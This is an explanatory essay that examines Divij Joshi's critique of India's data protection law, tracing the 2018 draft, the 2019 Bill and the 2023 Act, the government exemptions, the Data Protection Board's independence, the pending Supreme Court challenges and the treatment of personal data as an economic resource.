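# Divij Joshi on India's data protection law, from the 2019 Bill to the 2023 Act

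## Who Divij Joshi is, and how India's data protection law was made

Divij Joshi is an Indian lawyer and researcher who studies how governments use data and algorithms, and a critic of India's approach to protecting personal data. Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. India had no general data protection statute until Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the 2023 Act), most of which takes effect only in May 2027. In Joshi's view, the Act weakens people's rights over their data and exempts a range of government activities. He also argues more broadly that Indian policymakers treat data about citizens as raw material for industry, and that data protection law alone cannot regulate the software on which officials increasingly rely.

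Joshi was writing about privacy well before India had a statute on it. The *Divij Joshi* page of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research non-profit, lists pieces from 2014 on South Africa's data protection act, India's procedures for intercepting communications, and search and seizure in India and the United States. Joshi earned a law degree in Bangalore in 2016, practised as a litigator in Bombay and then moved into policy research. Joshi held a technology policy fellowship in 2019–20 at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and then did doctoral research at University College London. According to POINT's *Divij Joshi*, a conference speaker profile, Joshi completed that research in 2026 with a thesis on how digital platforms and data collection are changing the Indian state and economy, and is now a research fellow at ODI Global, a London think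 tank.

Most of Joshi's arguments on these subjects are in three works. The AI Observatory, which Joshi launched in December 2020, is an online catalogue of automated systems that Indian public agencies use to make decisions about people. The Mozilla Foundation put the count at more than 70. The book chapter *Automated Administration* (2022) is about how such systems fit with administrative law, the rules on how officials must reach decisions. The journal article *AI governance in India* (2024) is a critical history of Indian AI policy and the economic interests it serves.

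Joshi's main disagreement in these pieces is with the larger policy, and he judges the legislation in passing rather than clause by clause. His 2024 article gives the 2023 Act one sentence and the Bill that preceded it little more than a paragraph. The evidence for or against his judgments is mostly in the legal texts.

### The Puttaswamy judgment and proportionality

The constitutional background to the law is a dispute over Aadhaar, the programme under which the Indian government gives residents a twelve-digit identity number and stores their fingerprints and iris scans. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired high court judge, challenged it in the Supreme Court in 2012. The government's lawyers replied that the Constitution contains no right to privacy, and relied on two precedents, from an eight-judge bench in 1954 and a six-judge bench in 1962. Only a larger bench could overrule both, so the court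 convened nine judges. On 24 August 2017, they unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right, which they drew chiefly from Article 21 of the Constitution, which guarantees life and personal liberty.

The more lasting part of the judgment concerns how the state may limit the right. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine judges, held that the state must act under a law (a departmental circular is not enough), have a legitimate aim, and use means proportionate to that aim. His examples of legitimate aims were broad, and included national security, preventing crime, encouraging innovation and stopping leakage from welfare schemes. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added that there must be procedural safeguards against abuse.

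The nine judges left Aadhaar to a smaller bench, which ruled in September 2018 and divided the proportionality test into further steps. Suppose the railways wanted to fingerprint every passenger to catch people travelling without tickets. The aim is legitimate, so a court would next ask whether fingerprinting helps to catch them and whether a less intrusive method, such as platform barriers, would work as well. If none would, the court would still have to weigh the lost fares against the harm of holding millions of fingerprints.

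It is unclear how much this test settles. In 2018, four of the five judges found that Aadhaar passed it for welfare payments, although they struck down the provision that let private companies use the number. Chandrachud, in dissent, applied much the same test and found that the programme failed. The test does reliably make the government answer certain questions.

It also bears on any data protection statute that Parliament passes. Fundamental rights mainly restrain the state and offer little protection against a bank or an app, so in 2017 the judges urged the government to set up a data protection regime. But a statute that lets officials collect and use data itself limits privacy. Passing it meets the requirement that such a limit have a basis in law, but doesn't show that the other requirements are met. The Hindu (2025) called the detailed rules under the 2023 Act a significant step forward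 in complying with Puttaswamy. That is fair as a description of having a regime, but it doesn't settle whether the Act's exemptions are proportionate, a question that challengers have since taken to the Supreme Court.

### From the 2018 draft to the 2023 Act

Two terms recur in every version of the law. A data principal is the person whom the data is about. A data fiduciary is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process it. PwC's *MeitY notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* reproduces the 2023 Act's wording, "determines the purpose and means of processing". When a family applies for a ration card, which entitles it to subsidised grain, each member is a data principal, and the state food department is the data fiduciary because it decides what details to ask for and what to do with them. For a child, "data principal" also includes the parents. European law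 uses the plainer terms "data subject" and "controller". The Indian drafters chose "fiduciary" to suggest a duty of trust, like a trustee's.

That choice came from the Srikrishna Committee, which the government appointed in July 2017 while the nine judges were still hearing the privacy case. The committee, led by retired Supreme Court judge B.N. Srikrishna, reported in July 2018 with a draft bill. It proposed a general data protection statute, close in design to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, that would bind both companies and the government. A new regulator, the Data Protection Authority, would write the detailed rules and enforce them.

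In December 2019 the government introduced its own version in Parliament, the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019 (the 2019 Bill). It was still a general statute with a rule-making Authority, but it gave ministers more freedom to exempt state agencies. It also let the government demand non-personal data from companies, meaning data that does not identify anyone, such as a taxi firm's figures for traffic on a given road or anonymised medical records.

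Parliament sent the 2019 Bill to a committee of both houses, the Joint Parliamentary Committee, which spent two years on it. The committee's December 2021 report included a rewritten text, the Data Protection Bill 2021 (the 2021 draft). The committee wanted one law for personal and non-personal data, under a single Data Protection Authority, so it dropped "Personal" from the title.

The government never took up that text. In August 2022 it withdrew the 2019 Bill, which Joshi links to fears for data-based innovation, and in November 2022 it published a new draft for comment. The new draft had 30 clauses, down from 98 in the 2019 Bill, and covered only personal data in digital form. It replaced the Data Protection Authority with a Data Protection Board, which would inquire into breaches and impose penalties, and gave the power to make rules to the central government.

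The 2023 Act, which has 44 sections, keeps that design and covers digital personal data. A data fiduciary needs either consent or one of a list of "legitimate uses" to process that data. Data principals can ask to see, correct and erase their data, and the Board can impose penalties of up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees. After five years of drafting, the government introduced the final bill on 3 August 2023, both houses had passed it by 9 August, and the President gave assent on 11 August.

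The 2023 Act's largest departure from the Srikrishna Committee's plan is that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which also promotes India's technology industry, writes the detailed rules. MeitY published draft rules on 3 January 2025 and received 6,915 comments, by the Press Information Bureau's count. Its final *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), or the 2025 Rules, followed in November. The 2025 Rules are secondary legislation. They set a timetable and cover practical matters such as breach reporting and the notices data fiduciaries must give.

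Joshi's AI Observatory appeared while the Joint Parliamentary Committee was still examining the 2019 Bill. The chapter on automated administration came out in September 2022, between the withdrawal of that Bill and the new draft, when India had no data protection bill under consideration. Only the 2024 article came after the 2023 Act, and it preceded the 2025 Rules by more than a year. Joshi's one sentence on the Act is therefore a judgment of the statute alone, made before anyone outside the ministry knew how it would work in practice.

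### What is in force in December 2026

The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) lists three dates, and MeitY kept to them in its latest statement.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the legal creation of the Data Protection Board, the power to make rules, and an amendment to the Right to Information Act |
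| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to inquire when they breach their conditions of registration |
| 13 May 2027 | Notice and consent, legitimate uses, the rights of data principals, the duties of data fiduciaries, and the main inquiry and penalty powers |

A consent manager is a company that lets people give, review and withdraw consent to many data fiduciaries from one place. Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 2 crore rupees (20 million). They can now register, but the provisions that let people use consent managers to deal with companies don't take effect until the May 2027 stage, as Rijo (2026) points out in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*.

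The family with the ration card cannot yet use the Act to see or correct the data the food department holds on them, and the Board cannot yet fine the department for losing it. Until May 2027, the main general protection is section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000, which makes companies pay compensation when they are negligent with sensitive personal data but does not cover government departments.

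One consequential part of the 2023 Act, an amendment to the Right to Information Act 2005, took effect at once. The 2005 Act lets citizens demand records from public bodies. The amendment widens its exemption for personal information and deletes the public-interest test from that exemption. An applicant now has to rely on a general clause of the 2005 Act, which still allows a public body to release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* therefore somewhat overstates the effect when it describes a bar on disclosing personal information about public officials even where disclosure serves a larger public interest.

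The timetable could still move. Mondaq reported a ministry proposal to bring forward the power to designate "significant data fiduciaries", which have extra duties because their data processing is large or risky. In October, India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reported on a government order clarifying the requirements for audits and for consent for children and people with disabilities. The ministry's statement of 14 November 2026, as reported in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), still gives 13 May 2027 as the date the rights, duties and penalties take effect. Some sources put each date a day later, including the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas and a Delhi government circular to its departments. The notification of the 2025 Rules is dated 13 November 2025, but the law firm says it was published in the official gazette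 on the 14th.

The Board's unfilled posts are a more serious gap. The Board has existed in law since November 2025, and in May 2026 the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) cites an official who said the ministry had not finalised any of the appointments as of 14 November. The ministry announced the portal through which companies apply to the Board for registration that same day.

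## Government exemptions and the independence of the regulator

Joshi writes in the 2024 article that the 2023 Act "substantially waters down rights over personal data", exempts various kinds of government processing and lets the central government exempt more. Joshi does not discuss the regulator or the Joint Parliamentary Committee's revisions there, so the arguments on those subjects come from others, mostly lawyers, policy researchers and opposition politicians.

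Parsheera (2025), in *Awaiting the Dawn of Data Protection Regulation in India*, finds that the 2023 Act has weaker protections than earlier drafts and gives government agencies broad exemptions. B.N. Srikrishna, whose committee wrote the first draft, said in July 2023 that the proposed exemptions caused him "great concern", according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. He also called for an independent data protection authority.

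### How the power to exempt agencies grew

Under section 42 of the Srikrishna Committee's 2018 draft, an agency could process personal data for state security only if an Act of Parliament authorised it, and only as far as the processing was necessary and proportionate. An agency that met these conditions was exempt from most of the draft's duties, but it still had to process data fairly and keep it secure. India's main intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Bureau and the Research and Analysis Wing, have no governing statute, so Parliament would have had to pass one before they could use the exemption.

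Clause 35 of the 2019 Bill moved the decision to the central government, which could exempt any government agency by order if it considered this "necessary or expedient" for one of several reasons, including state security and public order. "Expedient" is a low bar, since a measure can be convenient without being needed. An order could cover "all or any of the provisions" of the law, as quoted in The Citizen's *A Commodity So Lucrative It Will Encourage Data Breaches*. The government still had to record its reasons in writing, and the agency had to follow whatever procedure, safeguards and oversight the government's own rules set.

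Mozilla's *India's new data protection bill* (2019) praised the Bill's rules for companies but called its exceptions for government a "dramatic step backward" from the 2018 draft. Anirudh Burman of Carnegie India argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that the exemption clause could give national security agencies a new source of surveillance power, so that a privacy law might end up diluting privacy. This worry makes more sense if an agency could cite the exemption in court as the legal basis that Puttaswamy requires. Otherwise, the exemption would only let the agencies continue collecting data as they already did, with no general data protection law to restrain them.

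The Joint Parliamentary Committee kept the clause. It argued that people enjoy liberty and privacy only in a secure country, and that the clause resembled limits the Constitution already allows on other freedoms. It also said the government should use the power only in exceptional circumstances. Its main amendment defined the procedure an exempt agency must follow as one that is "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate". The word "proportionate" came from the 2018 draft, but it was less useful here because it applied only to the procedure, which the government would still write, and not to the decision to exempt the agency.

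Several members objected to the exemption power, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted. Mahua Moitra, an opposition member, called the bill Orwellian and complained of sweeping exemptions without proper safeguards, The Diplomat (2022) reported. In his dissent, Jairam Ramesh of the Congress party proposed that Parliament approve each exemption. He said he would have settled for the government laying its written reasons before both houses, but the majority did not accept even that.

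Section 17(2)(a) of the 2023 Act keeps the grounds in clause 35 almost unchanged but drops its safeguards. Once the central government names an "instrumentality of the State" in a notification, the Act stops applying to that body's processing (India Code, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). The government need not give reasons, set a time limit or create any oversight. The exemption also covers the central government's use of data it receives from an exempt body, such as a list of names passed to a ministry. Tech Policy Press points out that, under past Supreme Court rulings, "instrumentality" could include state-owned companies as well as the police.

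| Text | Who decides | Grounds | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft, section 42 | Parliament, by statute | State security | Necessity and proportionality; duties of fair processing and security remain |
| 2019 Bill, clause 35 | Central government, by order | Sovereignty and integrity, state security, foreign relations, public order, preventing incitement to related offences | Written reasons; procedure, safeguards and oversight under government rules |
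| 2021 draft, clause 35 | Central government, by order | As in the 2019 Bill | As in the 2019 Bill, but the procedure must be fair and proportionate |
| 2023 Act, section 17(2)(a) | Central government, by notification | Almost the same as in the 2019 Bill | Publication in the official gazette |

Publication is a small improvement. The public will at least learn which bodies are exempt, whereas clause 35 required only an order.

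Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who introduced the final bill, defended its exemptions in August 2023 by asking whether officials should stop to seek consent after a natural disaster, or whether the police should seek it before investigating an offender. Section 7 already allows processing without consent in disasters and medical emergencies, and section 17(1)(c) already lifts most of the Act's duties when anyone processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, so neither example is a reason for the government to need section 17(2)(a) as well.

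Economic Laws Practice (2026), an Indian law firm, bases a constitutional argument on that overlap. Under Section 17(1), a data fiduciary must still take responsibility for complying with the Act and take reasonable steps to secure the data. Section 17(2)(a) removes even those duties. It is hard to see how a duty to protect its files against theft would hinder a security agency's work, and Section 17(1)'s narrower exemption shows that Parliament had an alternative. This is a strong argument that the power is disproportionate.

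The firm's comparison with Europe is weaker. The firm cites Article 23 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows limits on people's rights only through legislation that sets out purposes and safeguards. But the Regulation doesn't apply to national security, which it leaves to each member state.

Section 17 takes effect only in May 2027, so no agency is exempt under it yet. The scope of the exemption is also somewhat uncertain. The phrase "in the interests of" security and the other grounds could describe the government's reason for naming a body, which would exempt everything that body does, including its payroll. It could also describe the processing itself, which would leave the payroll under the Act. The law firm assumes the first, broader reading, and no court has yet had reason to decide between them.

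### Exemptions that need no notification

Sections 7(b) and 17(4) also often come up in the same complaint. Each relaxes particular duties for the state without exempting an agency from the whole Act.

Section 7(b) lets a public body use personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit without asking for fresh consent. It applies if the person has already consented to the state's use of their data for any such purpose, or if the data is in a government database that the central government has notified. In the Act's example, a pregnant woman signs up for maternity benefits, and the government may then use her details to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. There is a decent case for this, since it spares poor families from filling in the same form for every scheme, but it also lets officials reuse their data for purposes the families never had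 in mind. Officials must still keep the data secure and follow the government's standards for processing it.

Section 7(b) also weakens people's rights, which supports Joshi's remark about watering down. Under sections 11 and 12, people can see, correct and erase their data only where they have consented to its use. A family that consented when it applied for a ration card can ask the food department for a summary of its data. If the department instead took the family's details from a notified database, the family seems to have no such right, even though those details may determine whether it gets grain. The 2019 Bill did not make access or correction depend on consent. It also included a right to move data between services, which the 2023 Act leaves out.

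Section 17(4) exempts state bodies from having to erase personal data when they no longer need it or when the person asks. They also need not correct it unless they use it to make a decision that affects the person. Someone could therefore require the state to correct a wrong income figure in a ration file, but not in a dataset used only for planning. Combined with section 7(b), this lets one department keep data indefinitely and another later use it to assess the same person for a different benefit.

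Joshi's point that the government can exempt more processing also fits section 17(5), which has attracted less attention. It allows the central government to exempt any data fiduciary from any provision, for any period it chooses, without specifying grounds for doing so. The power lasts five years from commencement, which means until May 2032 under the Act's rule on dates. Section 17(5) is looser, at least on grounds, than section 17(2)(a), which Economic Laws Practice calls the least constrained provision in the statute. It could also cover government departments, because the Act's definition of a "person" includes the state.

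### From the Data Protection Authority to the Data Protection Board

| | Data Protection Authority (2019 Bill) | Data Protection Board (2023 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Central government, on the advice of three senior civil servants | Central government, on the advice of a committee of civil servants and experts |
| Term | Five years, with no reappointment | Two years, with reappointment |
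| Powers | Regulations, codes of practice, inquiries, penalties and compensation | Inquiries, binding directions to the parties, and penalties |
| Government directions | Binding on questions of policy | No general power to direct the Board |
| Appeals | A tribunal, then the Supreme Court | The telecom disputes tribunal, then the Supreme Court |

The government's control over appointments goes back to the 2019 Bill. Under the 2018 draft, the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge would have headed the selection committee. The 2019 Bill replaced that committee with one made up of the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, and the secretaries for legal affairs and information technology. The Joint Parliamentary Committee added the Attorney General, an independent expert and the heads of two public institutes, but the government would have chosen all of these additional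 members. Under the 2025 Rules, the same three civil servants and two experts sit on the committee that recommends the Board's chairperson.

The shorter term matters more. Members of the Authority would have served five years without reappointment, while members of the Board serve two years and the government then decides whether to reappoint them. This gives members who want a second term a reason not to displease the government. The Board also needs the government's approval to appoint staff. The government can remove a member on listed grounds, including abuse of position, after a hearing.

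The 2023 Act improves on its predecessors by limiting the government's power to direct the regulator, which critics seldom mention. The 2019 Bill obliged the Authority to follow the government's written directions on questions of policy, and the Joint Parliamentary Committee wanted to extend that to every kind of question. The 2023 Act has no equivalent and describes the Board as "an independent body". Section 37 is titled "Power of Central Government to issue directions", but it covers only blocking public access to a repeat offender's service, and only after the Board has recommended it. The government can require information from the Board under section 36 and can ask it to reconsider a direction, but it can't tell the Board how to decide a case.

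Ministers have answered the criticism by saying that the Board is an adjudicator, not a regulator. This describes its powers accurately, since the ministry makes the rules, but it is a poor answer on independence. An adjudicator needs protection from the parties before it, and the government will sometimes be one of them. The answer may also cause the government difficulty in court, because it makes the Board easier to compare to a tribunal. In a 2020 case brought by the Madras Bar Association, the Supreme Court held that tribunal members should serve five-year terms and that the Chief Justice or their nominee should lead the committees that select them. Whether those rulings extend to a body like the Board is unsettled.

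Burman objected to the Authority itself, arguing in the 2020 Carnegie paper that the 2019 Bill gave it wide powers over much of the economy without enough checks to ensure that it used them reasonably. ThePrint's *New data bill carries one disappointment from previous versions*, a column on the 2022 draft, likewise welcomed the end of a "powerful and intrusive" authority, though it regretted that the exemptions for government agencies remained. The concern about the Authority is reasonable, because a single regulator writing rules for hospitals, banks and small shops could do a lot of damage, and an independent one would be harder to correct.

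When the Authority was abolished, the power to make rules passed to the ministry. The ministry must publish its drafts and lay the final rules before Parliament, where both houses can agree to change or annul them. These are real checks, but Economic Laws Practice notes that the Act doesn't require the government to lay notifications under section 17(2) before Parliament. The government has therefore kept the power that both Burman and the column objected to, and its use of that power receives less scrutiny than routine rules on privacy notices.

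### What happens to a complaint

If a government department covered by the Act leaks a family's records, the family must first use the department's own grievance procedure. It can then complain to the Board, which may inquire and impose a penalty if the department failed to take reasonable security measures. Either side can appeal to the telecom disputes tribunal. Penalties go into the central government's main account, even when a central government department pays them, so the family receives no money.

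Suppose instead that the leak comes from an agency that the government has exempted under section 17(2)(a). On the broader reading, the agency had no duty under the Act to secure the records or tell anyone about the leak. Economic Laws Practice writes that the Board has no jurisdiction in such a case because "there is no breach to investigate", so the tribunal would have no order to review. The family would have to argue in a High Court or the Supreme Court that the agency violated their constitutional rights, which is slow and expensive, and difficult for people who may not know that the agency holds their data.

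The complaints about exemptions and about the regulator are connected because resolving one would not resolve the other. Even a fully independent Board could do nothing about an exempt agency, and if a narrower exemption brought more agencies before the Board, its members would still depend on the government for reappointment.

The law firm goes a little too far when it suggests that the Board's closeness to government stops it from checking the exemption power. The Board's functions under the Act do not include reviewing exemption notifications, so changing how the government appoints its members would not enable it to do so.

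The Board can't hear complaints yet. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, observed in August that courts were already referring litigants to the Board, although it existed only in law. Hindustan Times reported that its posts were still unfilled in mid-November. If the first members take office in January 2027, their terms will end about 20 months after the Board gains its main powers.

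### The Supreme Court challenges

Several petitioners have asked the Supreme Court to strike down parts of the Act. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, lists them as the journalists Geeta Seshu and Nitin Sethi, the Software Freedom Law Centre, the news site The Reporters' Collective and the National Campaign for People's Right to Information. The provisions they challenge include section 7 on legitimate uses, section 17(2)(a), and the sections that set the qualifications of the Board's members and require government approval for its staff. They also challenge the repeal of section 43A of the Information Technology Act, under which people can claim compensation from negligent companies.

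The best indication so far of the judges' thinking comes from a hearing on a different provision, the amendment to the Right to Information Act. Roy, in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*, reports that on 7 August 2026 Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the law could prohibit all disclosure of digital personal information or had to "adopt a proportionate approach". The court may well ask whether an exemption from the whole Act is proportionate too. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so the petitioners can't count on the same scepticism there.

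A larger group, the Digital News Publishers Association, joined the litigation in October. It represents 21 publishers, including companies in the business groups of the industrialists Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani. Roy and Chatterjee (2026) report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* that the association objects that the Act, unlike the 2019 Bill, has no exemption for journalism. Reporters might have to notify the people they investigate, obtain their consent and erase their data on request. The association also challenges section 36, which lets the government demand information from any data fiduciary, arguing that the power has no judicial oversight and no test of necessity or proportionality. A newspaper would fear that officials could use the power to identify a source.

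On 27 October a bench led by Chief Justice Surya Kant refused to suspend the Act before hearing from the government, and asked the government to respond. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the court had listed the case for 17 November together with the earlier petitions. As far as published reports show, by early December the court had not ruled on the petitions or suspended any part of the Act, and the government had not published a written reply.

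## Personal data as an economic resource

In the 2024 article, Joshi argues that policymakers' view of citizens' data as raw material for industry shaped India's data protection bills.

Joshi starts with the history of India's technology sector, in which Indian firms mostly did outsourced work for foreign clients while foreign companies owned the online platforms and cloud services. As data analysis became more valuable, much of the profit from data about Indians went abroad, and policymakers responded by describing that data as a national resource. Joshi's main example is the 2018 AI strategy of NITI Aayog, the government's think tank. Joshi reads it as offering companies India's population as a test-bed and citizens' data as cheap raw material.

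Law and policy then make this data available to Indian AI companies. The state supports the market but keeps control of it, for instance by deciding which databases to open and to whom. Joshi suggests that it may use this control to favour Indian firms over foreign ones. It largely leaves the companies themselves to deal with harms such as discrimination. In 2020, four committees set up by MeitY recommended making more datasets available for AI, but for governance they relied on ethics, non-binding guidelines and self-regulation.

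Joshi calls this kind of economy "informational capitalism", a term taken from the American legal scholar Julie Cohen. Companies in it make money by collecting information and using it to predict or influence what people do. A lending app, for example, earns interest from its borrowers, but it can also use their repayment records to build a model for scoring other people. A business like this needs a steady supply of data and legal permission to use it. Privacy law matters to the argument because any statute that limits how companies may use data also establishes which uses are legal.

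### The evidence in the 2019 Bill

Joshi writes that the 2019 Bill "carved out specific exemptions" for credit scoring and fraud detection, both common uses of AI. This slightly overstates clause 14 of *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (2019), which allowed processing without consent for "reasonable purposes" that the Data Protection Authority would specify in regulations. The clause listed credit scoring and fraud detection among the purposes the Authority could choose, along with debt recovery, whistleblowing and search engines. Before approving a purpose, the Authority had to consider the effect on people's rights and whether companies could reasonably be expected to get consent, and it also had to set safeguards. European law is looser in this respect, since it lets a company judge for itself whether its "legitimate interests" justify using data without consent.

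The storage rules are harder to connect to an AI industry. Joshi says the Srikrishna Committee wanted data kept in India so that the government could take it for domestic AI development. The committee's 2018 draft required companies to keep at least one copy of all personal data in India, unless the government exempted a category. The 2019 Bill had already retreated from this:

| Type of data | Rule in clauses 33 and 34 of the 2019 Bill |
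|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Free to leave India |
| Sensitive personal data, such as health and financial records | Could go abroad with explicit consent and official approval of the transfer, but a copy had to stay in India |
| Critical personal data, which the government would define later | Processing only in India, with narrow exceptions |

Storing data locally doesn't give anyone else access to it. A hospital that keeps its records on a server in Mumbai still controls them, and an AI start-up in the same city has no more right to them than one in California. One condition for approving a foreign destination was that the transfer must not hamper law enforcement, which suggests that policing was at least part of the motive for requiring local storage.

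Clause 91 comes closer to what Joshi describes. It would have let the central government, after consulting the Authority, demand non-personal data from companies to target services better or make "evidence-based" policy. The government would have had to disclose its orders every year. The 2018 draft contained no such power. A ministry could have demanded a taxi firm's traffic figures to plan bus routes, for example, but the clause did not provide for passing them to a rival firm. It is therefore better evidence of state control than of a plan to supply industry with data. Joshi also sees in it an attempt to use AI for policy decisions, although the clause doesn't mention AI and would have applied equally to policy made without it.

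Many companies disliked the clause. Business Standard reported that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents Flipkart and the Indian arms of Google and Facebook, named non-personal data among its members' main concerns. BloombergQuint's *Personal Data Protection Bill* likened the power to compulsory purchase of land, except that landowners receive compensation. Anirudh Burman made a similar objection in the 2020 paper for Carnegie India, pointing out that Indian law lets the government override patents and copyright only in listed circumstances. This opposition doesn't refute Joshi, because newcomers stand to gain from data sharing even if companies that already hold data stand to lose. But it makes it harder to treat "private capital" as having a single set of interests.

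Clause 40, which the article doesn't cite, is the provision that best supports Joshi. It required the Authority to create a "sandbox", a trial scheme with relaxed rules, to encourage innovation in AI and other new technologies. For up to three years, companies in the scheme could have been excused from specifying clear purposes, collecting only necessary data and deleting it afterwards. Those duties are the most likely to hinder training a model on a large store of old records.

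According to JURIST's *India parliament committee publishes report on data protection bill* (2021), the Joint Parliamentary Committee brought non-personal data into the 2021 draft because it saw no clear line between personal and non-personal data. That is a respectable privacy argument, since matching an anonymised dataset against another one can sometimes identify people. The committee also had economic aims. Burman (2022), in *The Withdrawal of the Proposed Data Protection Law Is a Pragmatic Move*, writes that it "doubled down" on data sovereignty and on regulating data for economic benefit.

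Joshi has stronger evidence outside the Bill. A policy framework proposed in 2020 would have promoted trade in non-personal data, and a 2022 draft policy encouraged public agencies to share their datasets with Indian AI researchers and start-ups. Unlike clause 91, these proposals would send data from the state to companies, and Joshi's argument depends on that transfer.

### Why the government withdrew the Bill

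Joshi says the government withdrew the 2019 Bill "on the grounds that it would hurt data-based innovation". Joshi's source for this is a 2021 news report, which predates the withdrawal in August 2022.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, officially gave a different reason. Scroll.in's *Personal Data Protection Bill withdrawn after parliamentary panel recommends 81 amendments* (2022) reported him saying that the government would bring a new bill because the committee had proposed 81 amendments and 12 major recommendations. This doesn't fully explain the withdrawal either. Burman notes that a government can normally amend a bill before the final debate, so a complete withdrawal suggested a more serious rethink.

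Ministers also talked about innovation. ThePrint's *Why Modi govt withdrew the Personal Data Protection Bill* reports the government's position that the committee's changes would have hurt start-ups. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister, argued that large technology companies would simply have hired more lawyers to deal with a complicated law, according to Inc42's *Burden Of Data Protection Bill Would Have Hurt Startups*. The opposition politician Manish Tewari disagreed, calling the withdrawal a win for big tech.

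Joshi is right that the government gave harm to innovation as a reason, but wrong to present it as the only one. The ministers complained mostly about the cost of compliance, and a start-up can object to paying for audits and lawyers without wanting freer access to anyone's data.

### What the 2023 Act dropped

The 2023 Act dropped or changed all three of Joshi's examples from the 2019 Bill. It contains no power to demand non-personal data. Section 16 lets companies send personal data to any country unless the government restricts transfers there. Credit scoring is not among the "legitimate uses" that need no consent, although lenders may look into the finances of people who have already defaulted. The Act is more permissive about fraud detection, because it lifts most duties when a company processes data to prevent or detect offences.

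Joshi could fairly reply that some of these policies have moved elsewhere. Chandrasekhar said at the time of the withdrawal that non-personal data fell under other laws, Business Standard reported. Several sector regulators also already require companies to keep data in India, and the Act leaves those requirements in place, according to *Cross border data transfers under the DPDP Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Economic Laws Practice. Burman (2023), in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, gives the Reserve Bank of India as an example and warns that if other regulators follow it, the Act's liberal approach may have little effect.

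The ministry has also brought back part of the old approach. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) describe in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* how the draft rules proposed that significant data fiduciaries keep certain personal data in India. The government would specify which data, on a committee's advice. The final 2025 Rules retain this power.

Joshi's account would fit almost any data storage rule if strict rules show the state securing data for Indian industry and looser ones show it clearing obstacles to innovation. It would be easier to test if Joshi said which companies the government was trying to help. For instance, storage requirements might help Indian data centres but raise costs for Indian start-ups that rent foreign cloud services.

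### Public data, research and start-ups

Three other provisions of the 2023 Act support Joshi better, though the article doesn't discuss them.

Section 3(c)(ii) excludes personal data from the Act if the person concerned has made it public, or if someone else has done so under a legal obligation. India Code's text gives the example of a woman who reveals personal details on social media while blogging. The 2019 Bill let the Authority waive consent for several purposes, including the use of public data, subject to safeguards. The Act applies no safeguards to data excluded in this way. If the law obliges a food department to publish its list of ration-card holders, a company can copy the list and train a model on it without telling the families.

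The exemption depends on who made the data public, so it isn't a general permission to train AI on whatever is online. It covers a woman's own blog post, but not a photograph of her that a friend posts, a leaked medical record or, in most cases, a newspaper article about her. A company that copies millions of web pages will collect all of these and often be unable to tell them apart. The Act also doesn't specify what happens if she later deletes the post, or whether the exemption covers what a model infers about her health from it.

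For the rest of the data, a company needs consent or another exemption. Unlike European law, the Act has no general ground like "legitimate interests", and getting consent from everyone who appears on the web is impossible in practice. In this respect the Act is less friendly to AI companies than one would expect from Joshi's account.

Companies may instead rely on section 17(2)(b), which exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics. They must not use the data to make a decision about a particular data principal, and they must follow standards in the 2025 Rules, which include collecting only what is necessary and keeping it secure. The 2019 Bill was stricter because it required the Authority to be satisfied, among other things, that anonymised data would not serve the purpose and that there was no risk of significant harm.

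The Act doesn't define research or confine it to universities, so a company could argue that training a model qualifies. Suppose a bank trains a scoring model on a million old loan records and uses it to assess a new applicant. On a literal reading of the Act, the bank has used the old records to build a tool and has made a decision only about someone who isn't in them. A court might well hold that building a commercial lending product is not research. The text supports either reading, and no court has ruled on the question because the section is not yet in force.

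Section 17(3) is the clearest case of a rule written with domestic industry in mind. It lets the government excuse chosen data fiduciaries, "including startups", from giving notice, keeping data accurate, erasing it when no longer needed and showing people what they hold. To count as a startup, a business must be incorporated in India and officially recognised. Exempted fiduciaries must still keep data secure and have consent or another legal basis for using it, though it is unclear how anyone can give informed consent without a notice. The government must consider the volume and nature of the data, so it could exempt only small firms with little data, but the section does not require this.

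### Burman's case for a narrower law

Burman, like Joshi, dislikes clause 91 and the power to exempt state agencies, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about regulating companies. In a paper for Carnegie India, Burman argues that the 2019 Bill imposed costly preventive duties on the whole economy without identifying the harms they would prevent. Burman would keep the requirement of consent, drop many of the other duties, and hold companies responsible for specific injuries such as fraud, identity manipulation and discrimination on grounds the constitution protects. On this view, the retreat from the 2019 Bill was mostly an improvement. Burman calls the 2023 Act "modest and pragmatic", but objects to how much discretion it gives the government.

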